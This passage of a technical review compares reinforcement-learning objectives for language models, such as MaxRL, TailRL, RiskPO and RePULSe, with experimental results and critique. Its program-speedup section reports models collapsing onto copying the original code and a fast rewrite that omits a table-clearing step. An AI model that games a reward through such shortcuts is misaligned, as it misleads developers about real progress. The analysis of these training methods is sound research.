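### Experiments with MaxRL

In image classification, the exact gradient of log p is available, so Tajwar and colleagues could compare MaxRL with its limit, ordinary supervised training. They trained a randomly initialized network on ImageNet and rewarded it only for sampling the right label. Average-reward training barely improved on the starting point, even with many samples per image. MaxRL came closer to supervised training as the number of samples grew.

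They then trained a 3-million-parameter model on a million different mazes, with 4 to 128 rollouts per maze. RLOO with 128 rollouts did worse than MaxRL with 4 on every pass@k they measured. GRPO with 128 rollouts did worse than MaxRL with 16.

A third test trained a 360-million-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, for up to 50 passes through the training problems. The table gives results in percent. PKPO, the uncentered max@k method, optimized pass@16.

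| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.3 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| PKPO, k = 16 | 30.7 | 53.6 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 33.2 | 60.3 | 83.4 |

MaxRL beat PKPO even on pass@16, the metric PKPO optimizes. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that MaxRL makes better use of the rollouts by combining many values of k. PKPO's lack of centering may also explain part of the gap. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL took about 30 to overtake them, so a developer who trains for fewer passes might see no benefit from MaxRL.

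MaxRL's advantage in single-answer accuracy was smaller with larger models. Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 math problems, using 16 rollouts per prompt. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to GRPO's or better, and MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to reach the same pass@k. When they drew 4,096 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 23 problems at least once both before this training and after training with GRPO. The version trained with MaxRL solved 27.

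Overlapping teams, mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, developed MaxRL and its extension to graded rewards and ran the experiments on both. Song and colleagues, some of whom helped develop MaxRL, use it on both sides of most comparisons, so their results provide little evidence of how it performs against other objectives.

### Every reward threshold at once

The simplest extension of MaxRL to graded rewards maximizes the logarithm of the average reward. This divides the centered rewards by the group mean, which again changes how much each group counts but not how answers compare within it. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, instead apply the logarithm at every level of reward. Their method, TailRL, starts from the fact that the average of a reward between 0 and 1 is the area under a curve of probabilities:

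E[R] = ∫ P(R > τ) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

Each threshold τ turns the graded reward into a right-or-wrong one, since an answer either exceeds τ or does not. TailRL replaces each probability with its logarithm:

J = ∫ log P(R > τ) dτ.

Suppose that 50% of a model's answers earn 0, 40% earn 0.5 and 10% earn 1. An answer then has a 50% chance of exceeding any threshold below 0.5 and a 10% chance of exceeding any threshold from 0.5 to just below 1. TailRL gives these two ranges gradient weights of 2 and 10. Improving a small share of answers from 0.5 to 1 therefore counts five times as much as improving the same share from 0 to 0.5, although both changes raise the average equally.

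With right-or-wrong rewards, every threshold describes the same event and TailRL becomes MaxRL. The series carries over too, with max@k in place of pass@k:

∇J = ∇ max@1 + (1/2) ∇ max@2 + (1/3) ∇ max@3 + …

The objectives can all be written as a weight on the gradient of P, the probability of exceeding a threshold. The row for 16 rollouts is for the estimator without centering.

| Objective | Weight | P = 0.01 | P = 0.1 | P = 0.5 | P = 0.9 |
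|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max@8 | 8(1 − P)⁷ | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 |
| TailRL, 16 rollouts | (1 − (1 − P)¹⁶)/P | 14.9 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| TailRL, limit | 1/P | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Unlike max@8, TailRL continues to reinforce reward levels that the model usually exceeds, which weakens the incentive to produce exceptional answers at the expense of ordinary ones.

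### From four rewards to four weights

To estimate the gradient from a group, TailRL shares one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the rollouts that exceed it. Take a group with rewards 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0:

1. All four rollouts exceed the thresholds between 0 and 0.2, so each earns 0.2/4 = 0.05.
2. Three rollouts exceed those between 0.2 and 0.5, and each earns another 0.3/3 = 0.10.
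3. Only the best rollout exceeds those between 0.5 and 1.0, so it earns the whole remaining 0.50.

The raw weights are the totals, and subtracting their mean of 0.25 centers them. For comparison, the last row shows the rewards minus their own mean.

| Reward | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TailRL, raw | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| TailRL, centered | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
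| Average reward, centered | −0.35 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.45 |

TailRL sums the weighted score functions without dividing by N, so rows can be compared only by the proportions within each. Average-reward training places 78% of the negative weight on the worst answer. TailRL places half of its negative weight on that answer and the other half on the two mediocre ones, which makes it harder for a mediocre answer to dominate the policy's outputs.

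As in MaxRL, the group size N is part of the objective, and centering N rollouts gives the first N − 1 terms of the series. The raw weights add up to the highest reward in the group, so bounded rewards limit the size of an update.

Unlike centered max@k, TailRL also distinguishes among the worst answers. In the earlier group of eight, with rewards 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 12, its centered weights are −1.38, −1.23, −1.07, −0.87, −0.62, −0.28, 0.22 and 5.22. The effective sample size of the raw weights is 2.8, between PKPO's 3.2 at k = 2 and 1.6 at k = 4, so much of TailRL's update still depends on the best answer.

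TailRL has no k or β, but the choice of reward scale has some of the same effect. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that giving some thresholds more weight than others is the same as applying TailRL to a stretched reward. For program speed, rewarding the logarithm of the speedup gives an improvement from 1× to 2× the same weight as one from 10× to 20×, while rewarding the speedup itself gives the larger jump ten times as much weight, before any weighting for rarity. Multiplying all rewards by a constant only rescales the update, so TailRL avoids the retuning that a fixed β requires.

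### Object localization

Ramasubramanian and colleagues first tested TailRL on a task where they could compute its exact gradient. A network draws a box around the main object in an ImageNet photograph, and the reward is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The network chooses each of the four box coordinates from 50 values, so there are 6.25 million possible boxes, few enough to calculate the full distribution of rewards.

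With this exact gradient, TailRL matched or beat supervised methods that see the true coordinates. With sampled boxes, TailRL outperformed GRPO and RLOO using 16 rollouts per image to their 1,024. Its advantage was largest on very small or nearly full-frame objects, where the average overlap was 0.49 for TailRL and about 0.30 for GRPO and RLOO. At 1,024 rollouts, PKPO matched TailRL on the best of 1,024 boxes but had a clearly lower average overlap.

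The task also shows the drawback of a single cutoff, which doesn't reward improvement beyond it. When Ramasubramanian and colleagues counted any overlap above 0.5 as a success and trained with MaxRL, only 2% of the final boxes had an overlap above 0.9, compared with 39% for TailRL, which used the graded reward. The two methods were about equal at the 0.5 cutoff.

### Mazes with almost no initial successes

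The maze experiment varied how rare the best outcome was at the start of training. A 3-million-parameter model wrote out a path through a 17-by-17 maze. It earned partial reward for ending near the goal and the full reward of 1 only for a shortest path. Seven starting models found a shortest path in 0.012% to 0.83% of attempts. Training with each method then ran for 5,000 steps, with 256 mazes per step and 16 rollouts per maze, using three random seeds. At the lowest starting rate, the model finds on average about one shortest path every two steps, with 4,096 rollouts per step.

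When training started from the weakest models, TailRL learned reliably, but GRPO and RLOO did not. PKPO improved from every starting point but had a lower pass@1 than TailRL. Ramasubramanian's master's thesis, *The Tail and the Judge* (2026), describes the trained models as solving most mazes optimally. The differences between TailRL and the average-reward methods narrowed as the starting model improved. This fits the idea that rarity weighting matters most when good outcomes are possible but rare.

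Partial rewards probably helped too, since they let TailRL reinforce the best attempt in groups where no attempt found a shortest path. The method still needs enough rollouts to find a shortest path. Starting from a success rate of 0.024%, TailRL failed with 4 rollouts per maze, learned with 16, and improved little with more.

### Clicking the right button

In the third experiment, a vision-language model was given a screenshot and an instruction and had to output the coordinates of where to click. The reward combined closeness to the target, a bonus for hitting it, and a smaller bonus for a readable answer. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 70,528 examples, with eight rollouts per example. They tested the models on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of 1,581 tasks in professional software.

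TailRL and RLOO had similar pass@1, but RLOO gained much less from repeated attempts. The 3-billion-parameter TailRL model matched RLOO's pass@1024 with 8 attempts (128 times fewer), and the 7-billion-parameter model did so with 4 (256 times fewer).

These ratios overstate the practical saving. RLOO's curve had flattened long before 1,024 attempts, so a small difference in pass@k corresponds to a very large difference in k. A deployed agent also has no answer key for checking which of eight clicks is right. Each method had only one training run per model size, and the reported confidence intervals reflect variation among test tasks, not among training runs.

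### Faster programs and the copying shortcut

In the last experiment, Qwen3-1.7B had to make slow C++ programs run faster. A rewrite earned zero if it failed any test and otherwise earned its speedup over the original, measured in a processor simulator so that timing noise could not affect the reward. Returning the original program unchanged always earned 1. Before training, 74.4% of the model's programs were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster.

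GRPO and RLOO both collapsed onto copying. More than 98% of their programs passed the tests, but their average reward settled just below 1, while TailRL's reached 2.92. Copying was therefore not the best policy even by average reward. Copies were already common and scored far above the many failures, so average-reward training reinforced them until the model produced almost nothing else.

TailRL is less likely than average-reward training to settle on copying because it gives more weight to rare, fast programs. Suppose that in a group of 16 programs, 12 are wrong, three are copies and one runs three times as fast. Average-reward training gives the fast program 4.2 times the weight of a copy, while TailRL gives it 33 times the weight. At the start of training, however, only about 29% of groups contain a faster program. In the other groups, TailRL reinforces copying, as average-reward training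 does.

On 878 test problems, the best of 1,024 programs had an average speedup of 7.7× with TailRL, compared with 0.98× for GRPO and 0.96× for RLOO. The training results are averages over three runs per method, and TailRL was still improving when training ended after 300 steps. These results are strong evidence against average-reward training on this task, but not strong evidence that TailRL is better than other tail objectives, because the experiment included neither max@k nor exponential weights. Speedups also have no upper limit, so one extreme program can dominate an update, which the theory rules out by assuming bounded rewards.

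TailRL achieved its gain while producing a lower share of correct programs than the copying models did. That matters little to a developer who has good tests and can keep the original when a rewrite fails, but it makes a single untested rewrite riskier.

The size of a speedup is also a poor measure of how inventive a rewrite is. On one test problem, calculating the edit distance between two strings, TailRL's best of 64 programs ran 27 times as fast as the original, and the untrained model's best ran 5 times as fast. The 27× program kept the original algorithm but replaced the C++ string and input functions with simpler C versions and omitted a step that cleared a table of about a million entries.

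## Training language models on their worst outcomes

Weighting rare successes suits a developer who generates many answers and keeps the best. A chatbot's user usually sees only one answer, so the developer may care more about how bad that answer could be. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) tested the most direct approach, which is to train only on the lowest-scoring answers. Three other studies emphasize bad outcomes, but each takes them from a different pool.

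| Study | What it compares | What it emphasizes |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | One answer to each of 128 prompts | The worst 40% or 20% by the end of training |
| Ren and colleagues | Bundles of five answers to five questions | The lowest 80%, with extra weight on the lowest 20% |
| *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* | 32 answers to the same prompt | The worst 10% to 90%, as the user chooses |
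| *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* | Answers to the same prompt | No fixed share, but exponentially more weight on lower rewards |

None of the four studies measures the variance of the policy gradient in its experiments, so a higher score is not evidence of lower variance.

### Dropping the better answers

Chaudhary and colleagues start from ordinary training against a reward model. Each step generates one answer to each of 128 prompts and ranks the answers by reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The first 30 steps use the whole batch. The number of answers kept then falls linearly until 95% of training is over, much like CeSoR's soft-risk schedule. It ends at 52 in a movie-review task with α = 0.4, and at 26 in a toxicity task with α = 0.2. Over a whole run, the schedule discards about 27% of the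 answers in the first task and 38% in the second.

The CVaR formula weights each kept answer by R − q and so never makes one more likely. Chaudhary and colleagues instead pass the kept answers to PPO, which compares them with a value model's predictions, and then standardize the weights to a mean of zero, so some kept answers become more likely. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs* describes a similar attempt that failed. When its method trained on low-reward answers with their own average reward as the baseline, the model learned to produce bad answers that were not quite the worst.

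Chaudhary and colleagues' method probably avoids this failure because it ranks across prompts. The filter selects mainly hard prompts, and the value model compares each answer with what the language model usually achieves on them. The update therefore resembles average-reward training on hard prompts.

In the experiments, the model's task was to continue a movie review as positively as possible, or to continue a comment or web text without toxicity. The table gives the average score on the least favorable test prompts; higher scores are better. Numbers after ± are standard deviations over three training runs.

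| Task and model | Supervised start | Ordinary training | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, GPT-2 | −2.47 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 0.53 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 1.15 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |
| Movie reviews, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | −2.47 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The improvement on the two toxicity tasks is large compared with the variation between runs. On the movie reviews, the ranges for GPT-2 overlap, and GPT-J had only one run. These scores measure how the models handle hard prompts, not how often a model gives a rare bad answer to an ordinary prompt.

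Risk-averse training also raised the average reward over all test prompts, from 1.01 to 1.24 for GPT-J and from 4.29 to 4.58 on RealToxicityPrompts. If ordinary training had already found the best average, a method that sacrifices the average to protect the tail should not exceed it. The ordinary runs may have stopped too early, or risk-averse training may have moved further from the starting model. Changes in perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of texts, are consistent with the second explanation. When Chaudhary and colleagues lowered α from 0.4 to 0.2 on movie reviews, average reward rose from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

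The paper's analysis of training stability plots average rewards and answer length. It shows that the model did not raise its score by repeating a word such as "great", but it provides little information about gradient noise.

### RiskPO and its bundles

RiskPO, the method of Ren and colleagues, weights low scores more heavily and ignores the highest. Writing q(u) for the u-quantile of the score, its objective, mixed value-at-risk, is

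MVaR = (1 + ω) ∫ q(u) du + ∫ q(u) du,

where the first integral runs from 0 to α and the second from α to β. With the paper's settings of α = 0.2, β = 0.8 and ω = 0.5, the lowest 20% of scores count one and a half times, the next 60% count once, and the top 20% do not count.

The weight for a score R has three cases:

- 0, if R is at or above q(β)
- R − q(β), if R lies between the two quantiles
- R − q(β) − ω(q(α) − R), if R is below q(α)

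RiskPO in effect caps the reward at q(β), as return capping does, and adds an extra penalty below q(α). Its weights are never positive, so it never directly reinforces an answer, and good answers gain probability only because others lose it.

Right-or-wrong rewards are too coarse for such an objective, so RiskPO samples ten answers to each of five questions and shuffles them into ten bundles, each with one answer per question. A bundle's score is its number of correct answers, from 0 to 5, and all five answers receive the bundle's weight. The algorithm tracks the two quantiles across training steps instead of computing them from each batch.

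If the model answers each of the five questions correctly 60% of the time, the 0.2-quantile of the bundle score is 2 and the 0.8-quantile is 4.

| Correct answers in the bundle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1% | 8% | 23% | 35% | 26% | 8% |
| Weight of all five answers | −5 | −3.5 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

### What bundling does to credit

One of these bundles might contain a correct answer to the first question and four wrong answers to the others, so all five get a weight of −3.5. Another might contain a wrong answer to the first question and four correct answers to the others, so all five get a weight of zero. The update then makes the correct answer to the first question less likely and leaves the wrong one alone.

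This error averages out over many bundles. A correct answer gets an average weight of −0.74 and a wrong one −1.70. Only the difference between these weights affects the expected update, and that difference is 0.96, almost the same as the 1 in average-reward training.

But the noise is much greater, because each answer's weight now depends on four unrelated answers. The average squared weight, the rough measure of noise used earlier, is 2.46 in this example, compared with 0.24 for average-reward training with the ideal baseline. Subtracting the average weight as a baseline would reduce it to 1.20, which is still five times the average-reward figure.

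Bundling also weakens the emphasis on hard questions. Let S be the number of correct answers among a question's four companions, and let A be the weight for each bundle score. If the question's success rate is p, its expected update is

E[A(S + 1) − A(S)] ∇p.

The factor in front of ∇p depends on the companions, not on the question's own difficulty. In the example, it is 1.5 if the other four answers are all wrong and 0 if they are all correct. RiskPO draws the companions at random, so every question has the same factor on average. The expected update is therefore a multiple of the average-reward update, apart from errors in the tracked quantiles and the limits on how far one step may move the model.

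The score distribution leads to the same conclusion. The probability that a random answer to a random question is correct is the model's overall accuracy. The score of a random bundle of five therefore follows a binomial distribution that depends only on this accuracy, so any risk measure of the score also depends only on accuracy. Bundling questions of similar difficulty would change this, because low scores would then indicate hard questions.

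Ren and colleagues argue that bundling avoids the zero weights that occur when every answer in a group is wrong. Bundling does make the weights nonzero, but if the model can never solve a question, they vary only with the answers to the other four questions in the bundle. The unsolvable question's expected gradient is therefore still zero, and bundling only adds noise. For a question that the model solves occasionally, the failures provide only a weak signal, as explained earlier.

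### RiskPO's results

Ren and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen on the DAPO math problems. The table shows single-answer accuracy in percent. The larger test sets are AMC, MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, with 83 to 675 problems each.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of the four larger sets | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 23.3 | 20.0 | 49.1 | 40.0 |
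| GRPO | 20.0 | 20.0 | 50.6 | 40.4 |
| DAPO | 26.6 | 30.0 | 51.7 | 43.9 |
| RiskPO | 33.3 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 46.7 |

RiskPO has the highest accuracy on all six sets, but its average lead of 2.8 points over DAPO depends heavily on AIME, which has only 30 problems per year. Three more correct AIME answers account for about 60% of that lead. On the four larger sets, the average lead is 1.7 points. The gains over GRPO were smaller in other fields: 1 point on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and 0.8 points on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. The tables don't show how much results vary between training runs.

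In ablations on MATH and GSM8K with another 1.5-billion-parameter model, RiskPO's average accuracy was 65.8% without bundling, below GRPO's 66.6%. It rose to 68.3% with bundles of five but was only 66.7% with bundles of ten. Ren and colleagues suggest that quantile tracking is unstable with small bundles, and that large bundles dilute the signal because too many answers share a weight.

The second explanation agrees with the calculation above, but the poor result without bundling is harder to explain. At 60% accuracy without bundling, a wrong answer gets a weight of −1 and a correct one gets zero, so the average squared weight is only 0.4, far below the 2.46 for bundles of five. Bundling therefore probably doesn't help by lowering noise.

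Accuracy also varied with ω, from 67.2% at ω = 0 to 68.3% at 0.5 and 67.9% at 1. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that extra attention to the lower tail helps. With random bundles, however, ω changes the noise in the update and its expected size but not its expected direction, and differences of about a point could also come from chance.

During training, RiskPO and GRPO had almost the same average reward, but RiskPO did clearly better on measures of the lower tail. RiskPO's average reward fluctuated slightly more, which Ren and colleagues attribute to its higher policy entropy. RiskPO also limits policy changes with one probability ratio per answer, while GRPO uses one per token, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the risk measure.

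### One model for many risk levels

The right tail level, α, depends on the use. A developer of a medical assistant may want α = 0.1, while a creative-writing tool may need much less caution. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* trains one model that takes α as an input, so users can change α without retraining. A small network converts α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers. These additions make up about 1% of the model's parameters, and training takes about 8% longer than it does for a model with a fixed α.

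Each step samples eight prompts, assigns each a random α from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and generates 32 answers per prompt. The learned quantile threshold described earlier then determines which answers count as bad for that prompt. At α = 0.1, about three of the 32 answers fall in the tail.

The main tests use Pythia-70M, a very small model, and include α values not used in training. The table shows CVaR on a safety task, where the score is the negative of a harmfulness rating. Standard deviations over five seeds are about 0.2.

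| Training | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Fixed at α = 0.5 | 5.75 | 7.49 | 8.87 | 9.10 |
| Fixed at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| A separate model for each α | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The risk-conditioned model nearly matches the separately trained ones. But on this task the model trained at α = 0.1 is almost as good at every level, so a developer could use that one instead. The toxicity results show the same pattern. The conditioned model had a sizable advantage over the model trained at 0.1 only on movie reviews at α = 0.8, where it scored 0.90 against 0.79, though the standard deviations were at least 0.2.

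Stating the risk level in an untrained model's prompt worked poorly, with a safety score of 0.98 at α = 0.2. On the safety task, the separately trained models won 52% to 56% of comparisons with the conditioned model, as judged by another language model, Gemma 4 31B.

The fixed-level models use Chaudhary and colleagues' method. Applying the new algorithm separately at each α outperformed that method in most cases, and the paper suggests that a hard selection of the worst answers works less well than a learned threshold. The two methods may also train on different tails. The paper describes the older method as taking the worst answers to each prompt, but Chaudhary and colleagues ranked answers to different prompts together.

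On noise, the paper offers a theoretical limit. With B prompts per step and N answers per prompt, the expected squared error of the policy gradient is at most

(c²/B)(1 + 1/N),

where c grows roughly as 1/α for the smallest tail level α in training. Halving that level about quadruples the bound. This is steeper than the 1/α growth derived earlier because the bound allows every rollout to have the largest possible weight. It also implies that more answers per prompt help little beyond a certain point. Going from 32 answers to infinitely many lowers the bound by only 3%, because the choice of prompts remains random.

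Actual noise could be far below this limit. Final safety scores varied about as much between seeds for models trained at α = 0.1 as for those trained at α = 0.9. This is mildly reassuring about small tail levels, but final scores can agree even when individual updates are noisy.

### Sampling bad answers on purpose

All these methods wait for the model to produce bad answers, which becomes less likely as training succeeds. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a group of 16 contains one only 1.6% of the time. RePULSe, the method of *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs*, trains a second language model, the proposal, to find such answers. Its target distribution is proportional to

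π(y | x) exp(−βR(y)),

which favors answers that have low rewards but are still plausible for the current policy. A training step works as follows:

1. The proposal generates a set of answers to a prompt.
2. Importance weights, scaled to add up to one, correct for the difference between the proposal and the target.
3. The weighted answers train the proposal to match the target more closely.
4. The policy generates its own answers for an ordinary RLOO update, and an additional term lowers the probability of the weighted bad answers.

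Suppose the harmful answers have a total probability of 0.1% and earn 10 points less than all others, and that β = 1. They then make up 96% of the target. If a proposal produces them just 20% of the time, 97% of groups of 16 answers still include at least one. Once training has reduced their probability to one in a million, they make up only about 2% of the target. The target is then almost identical to the policy, whose score functions average to zero, so the additional term approaches zero.

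Scaling the importance weights keeps each one at or below 1 but biases the estimate. With long answers, one weight could still dominate, but the experiments used answers of at most 100 tokens.

In the simplest experiment, DistilGPT2 completed one prompt with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability that it would produce a word from a list of bad words. Standard training lowered this probability quickly but then made little progress. RePULSe kept lowering it and reached a much lower probability than standard training, with nearly the same average reward.

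Larger tests used SmolLM-135M with 20-token answers and Llama-3.2-1B with 100-token answers, on a mix of ordinary and adversarial prompts. RePULSe generates two sets of answers per step, so it made half as many policy updates as the other methods for the same number of samples. It still had a better trade-off between average return and the share of very low-reward answers, although for SmolLM only where that share was already low. One comparison method used the same additional term but took its bad answers from the policy's own samples. RePULSe's advantage over this method is good evidence that the learned proposal helps.

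RePULSe also appeared more resistant to an automated attack that adds ten optimized tokens to a prompt, but each model faced only ten such attacks.

Sampling bad answers more often should make the estimate of the additional term less noisy, for the same reason that sampling the tail helped Greenberg and colleagues. The paper's own variance argument covers only how the proposal is trained. Its loss gives no update once the proposal matches the target, whereas a simpler loss keeps giving updates that average to zero but add noise.

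RePULSe's efficiency depends on the policy having nearly stopped improving, so that extra ordinary updates add little. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, training took longer to converge, and RePULSe fell far behind methods that made twice as many updates. The proposal also has few examples to learn from if the model rarely fails from the start. The proposal is a model trained to produce harmful answers, and a capable one could cause serious harm if someone stole or leaked it.

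## Loss of diversity and loss of single-answer accuracy

Ren and colleagues present RiskPO as a remedy for entropy collapse, the rapid loss of variety in a model's answers during training. Jiang and colleagues report that RS-GRPO also explores more than GRPO, although it emphasizes high rewards and RiskPO emphasizes low ones. Best-of-k objectives sometimes make a model less accurate when it answers only once, even as they improve its results over several attempts.

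### How an update changes entropy

Suppose that a small update changes log π(y | x) at the rate u(y). The probabilities must still sum to one, so u averages to zero over the policy's answers. Differentiating the entropy H then gives

dH/dt = −Σ π(y | x) u(y) log π(y | x) = −Cov(log π(y | x), u(y)).

An update lowers entropy when it favors answers that are already probable and raises entropy when it favors improbable ones. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) applies this relationship to whole answers, and *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) applies it to the choice of the next token.

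Linking entropy to training weights takes a further assumption. Ren and colleagues assume a tabular policy, in which every answer to every prompt has its own adjustable score, or logit. They also assume a natural-gradient update, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. Such an update raises each answer's logit by ηw(y), where η is the learning rate and w(y) is the answer's weight. To first order,

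change in H = −η Cov(log π(y | x), w(y)).

Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and each answer's weight is its reward minus the success rate. The covariance between log-probability and weight is 0.23 if only the 60% answer is correct, so entropy falls, and −0.14 if only the 10% answer is correct, so entropy rises. Average-reward training therefore lowers entropy mainly on prompts where the model already prefers the correct answer.

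Experiments on the link to training weights have given mixed results. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the covariance and the measured change in entropy, and suggests that the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than developers use. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the covariance gave the right direction of change for 42 of 44 pairs of successive checkpoints, with a median error of 12.7%, though the test left out failed runs. The two results may be compatible, because the first equation follows from calculus, while the second holds only if the optimizer moves each logit in proportion to its weight. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers using GRPO cannot compute the full covariance during training, because GRPO assigns no weight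 to tokens that the model did not sample.

### The premises of RiskPO's theorem

Ren and colleagues state in their Theorem 2 that the covariance between weights and log-probability is no larger for RiskPO than for average-reward weighting. By the second equation, a RiskPO step should then preserve at least as much entropy as an average-reward step.

The proof assumes that the model is unusually confident in both its best and its worst answers. Formally, let ψ(r) be the average log-probability of answers that earn reward r. The assumption is that ψ does not fall as rewards rise above the quantile q(β), does not rise as rewards increase toward the quantile q(α) from below, and is at least the overall average at both quantiles.

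For each threshold t, let k(t) be the covariance between log-probability and an indicator that equals 1 when the reward exceeds t and 0 otherwise. Subtracting RiskPO's covariance from the average-reward covariance leaves

∫ k(t) dt over t > q(β), minus ω ∫ k(t) dt over t < q(α).

Under the premise, k ≥ 0 above q(β) and k ≤ 0 below q(α), so the difference is at least zero. The first term comes from ignoring further improvement where the model is already confident and correct, and the second from the extra penalty on confident failures.

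For a single prompt with right-or-wrong rewards, the premise holds only in a trivial case. It requires the average log-probabilities of correct answers and of wrong answers to both be at or above the overall average. This is possible only if the two averages are equal, in which case both covariances that the theorem compares are zero.

RiskPO scores bundles of questions, but the proof covers a single answer. Its premise still fails for bundles in the simplest case. If a bundle contains five equally hard questions of the same kind, its average log-probability changes linearly with the number of correct answers, so it cannot be high both when all five are wrong and when all five are right.

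Ren and colleagues checked the premise by sampling 16 answers to each training question and plotting log-probability against the question's average reward. Log-probability was indeed higher for the easiest and the hardest questions. The pattern was similar on two test sets, but weak among the hardest problems in MATH. These results compare different questions, while the theorem concerns different answers to the same question. Differences in confidence between prompts do not enter the identity, because adding a constant to every weight for one prompt leaves a tabular policy unchanged.

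### Noise alone can lower entropy

The second equation describes the average first-order effect of an update and leaves out sampling noise. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability, and a random update moves the split to 60/40 or 40/60 with equal chance. The average probability of each answer is still 50%, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in either case.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. They consider a model that trains on its own answers, all with a reward of 1. The expected gradient is zero, but each sampled gradient is not. If entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every possible step, expected entropy falls with each update, though a single update can raise it.

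In Huang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the usual methods of computing advantages slowed the loss of entropy, with similar final rewards on the training set. They attribute the slower loss to lower variance. If they are right, gradient noise causes entropy collapse as well as wasting compute, and a tail objective with a noisy estimator could lose diversity faster than its expected gradient suggests. They did not test a tail objective, but Jiang and colleagues report rapid entropy collapse with PKPO, whose uncentered weights are never negative.

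### Why both tails are said to help

One possible explanation for the agreement between RiskPO and RS-GRPO is that RiskPO compares bundles of questions, while RS-GRPO compares answers to one prompt. A low bundle score may indicate hard questions, so RiskPO's lower tail would emphasize those. RS-GRPO gives a success more weight when successes are rare for that prompt. Both methods would then move training toward hard prompts.

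This explanation works for RS-GRPO. At β = 2, its prompt weight is 0.66 at a success rate of 60% and 1.95 at 10%. Average-reward training lowers the combined entropy of the two versions of the three-answer prompt above by 0.09η, while RS-GRPO raises it by 0.12η. An upper-tail objective can therefore preserve entropy by giving less weight to prompts where the model is already confident and right.

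Jiang and colleagues report measurements that partly agree with this. Entropy was lowest at β = 0 (average-reward training), but it did not rise steadily with β. They conclude that entropy may be a biased measure of exploration. For more direct evidence, they sampled 1,024 answers to each problem in five competition sets and found more distinct final answers after RS-GRPO than after GRPO.

The explanation fails for RiskPO because its random bundles give every question the same average influence. In the earlier example with 60% accuracy, the average gap between the weights of correct and wrong answers was 0.96 for RiskPO and 1 for average-reward training. The second equation predicts almost the same change in entropy for both methods.

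RiskPO nevertheless kept much higher entropy than GRPO during training. The two methods also limit policy changes differently, so Ren and colleagues' comparison of RiskPO with a risk-seeking version is a better test. The risk-seeking version has the same settings but emphasizes the top scores. Its entropy fell sharply, while RiskPO's fell at first and then stayed near 0.2. The risk-seeking version led on MATH for the first 50 steps, but then improved only from 52% to 54%, while RiskPO improved from 52% to 56%.

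The expected update does not explain this difference either. In the same 60% example, the risk-seeking version's average gap is 0.89, so its entropy should fall slightly more slowly than RiskPO's. The cause may be that RiskPO's weights are never positive. When Huang and colleagues gave every sampled answer a reward of −1, training penalized the model's most probable answers most often. This tended to raise entropy, with occasional sharp drops. RiskPO might preserve entropy for a similar reason, and centering its weights would be a simple test.

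### Entropy and useful variety

Falling entropy does not always mean that a model has lost useful answers. Huang and colleagues split the entropy for a prompt with success rate p into

H = h(p) + p H(correct) + (1 − p) H(wrong),

where H(correct) and H(wrong) are the entropies among correct and among wrong answers, and h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is at most 0.69. In their experiments, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Suppose the two values are 60 and 20. Raising accuracy from 40% to 80% then lowers total entropy from 44.7 to 28.5, even if the variety of correct answers stays the same.

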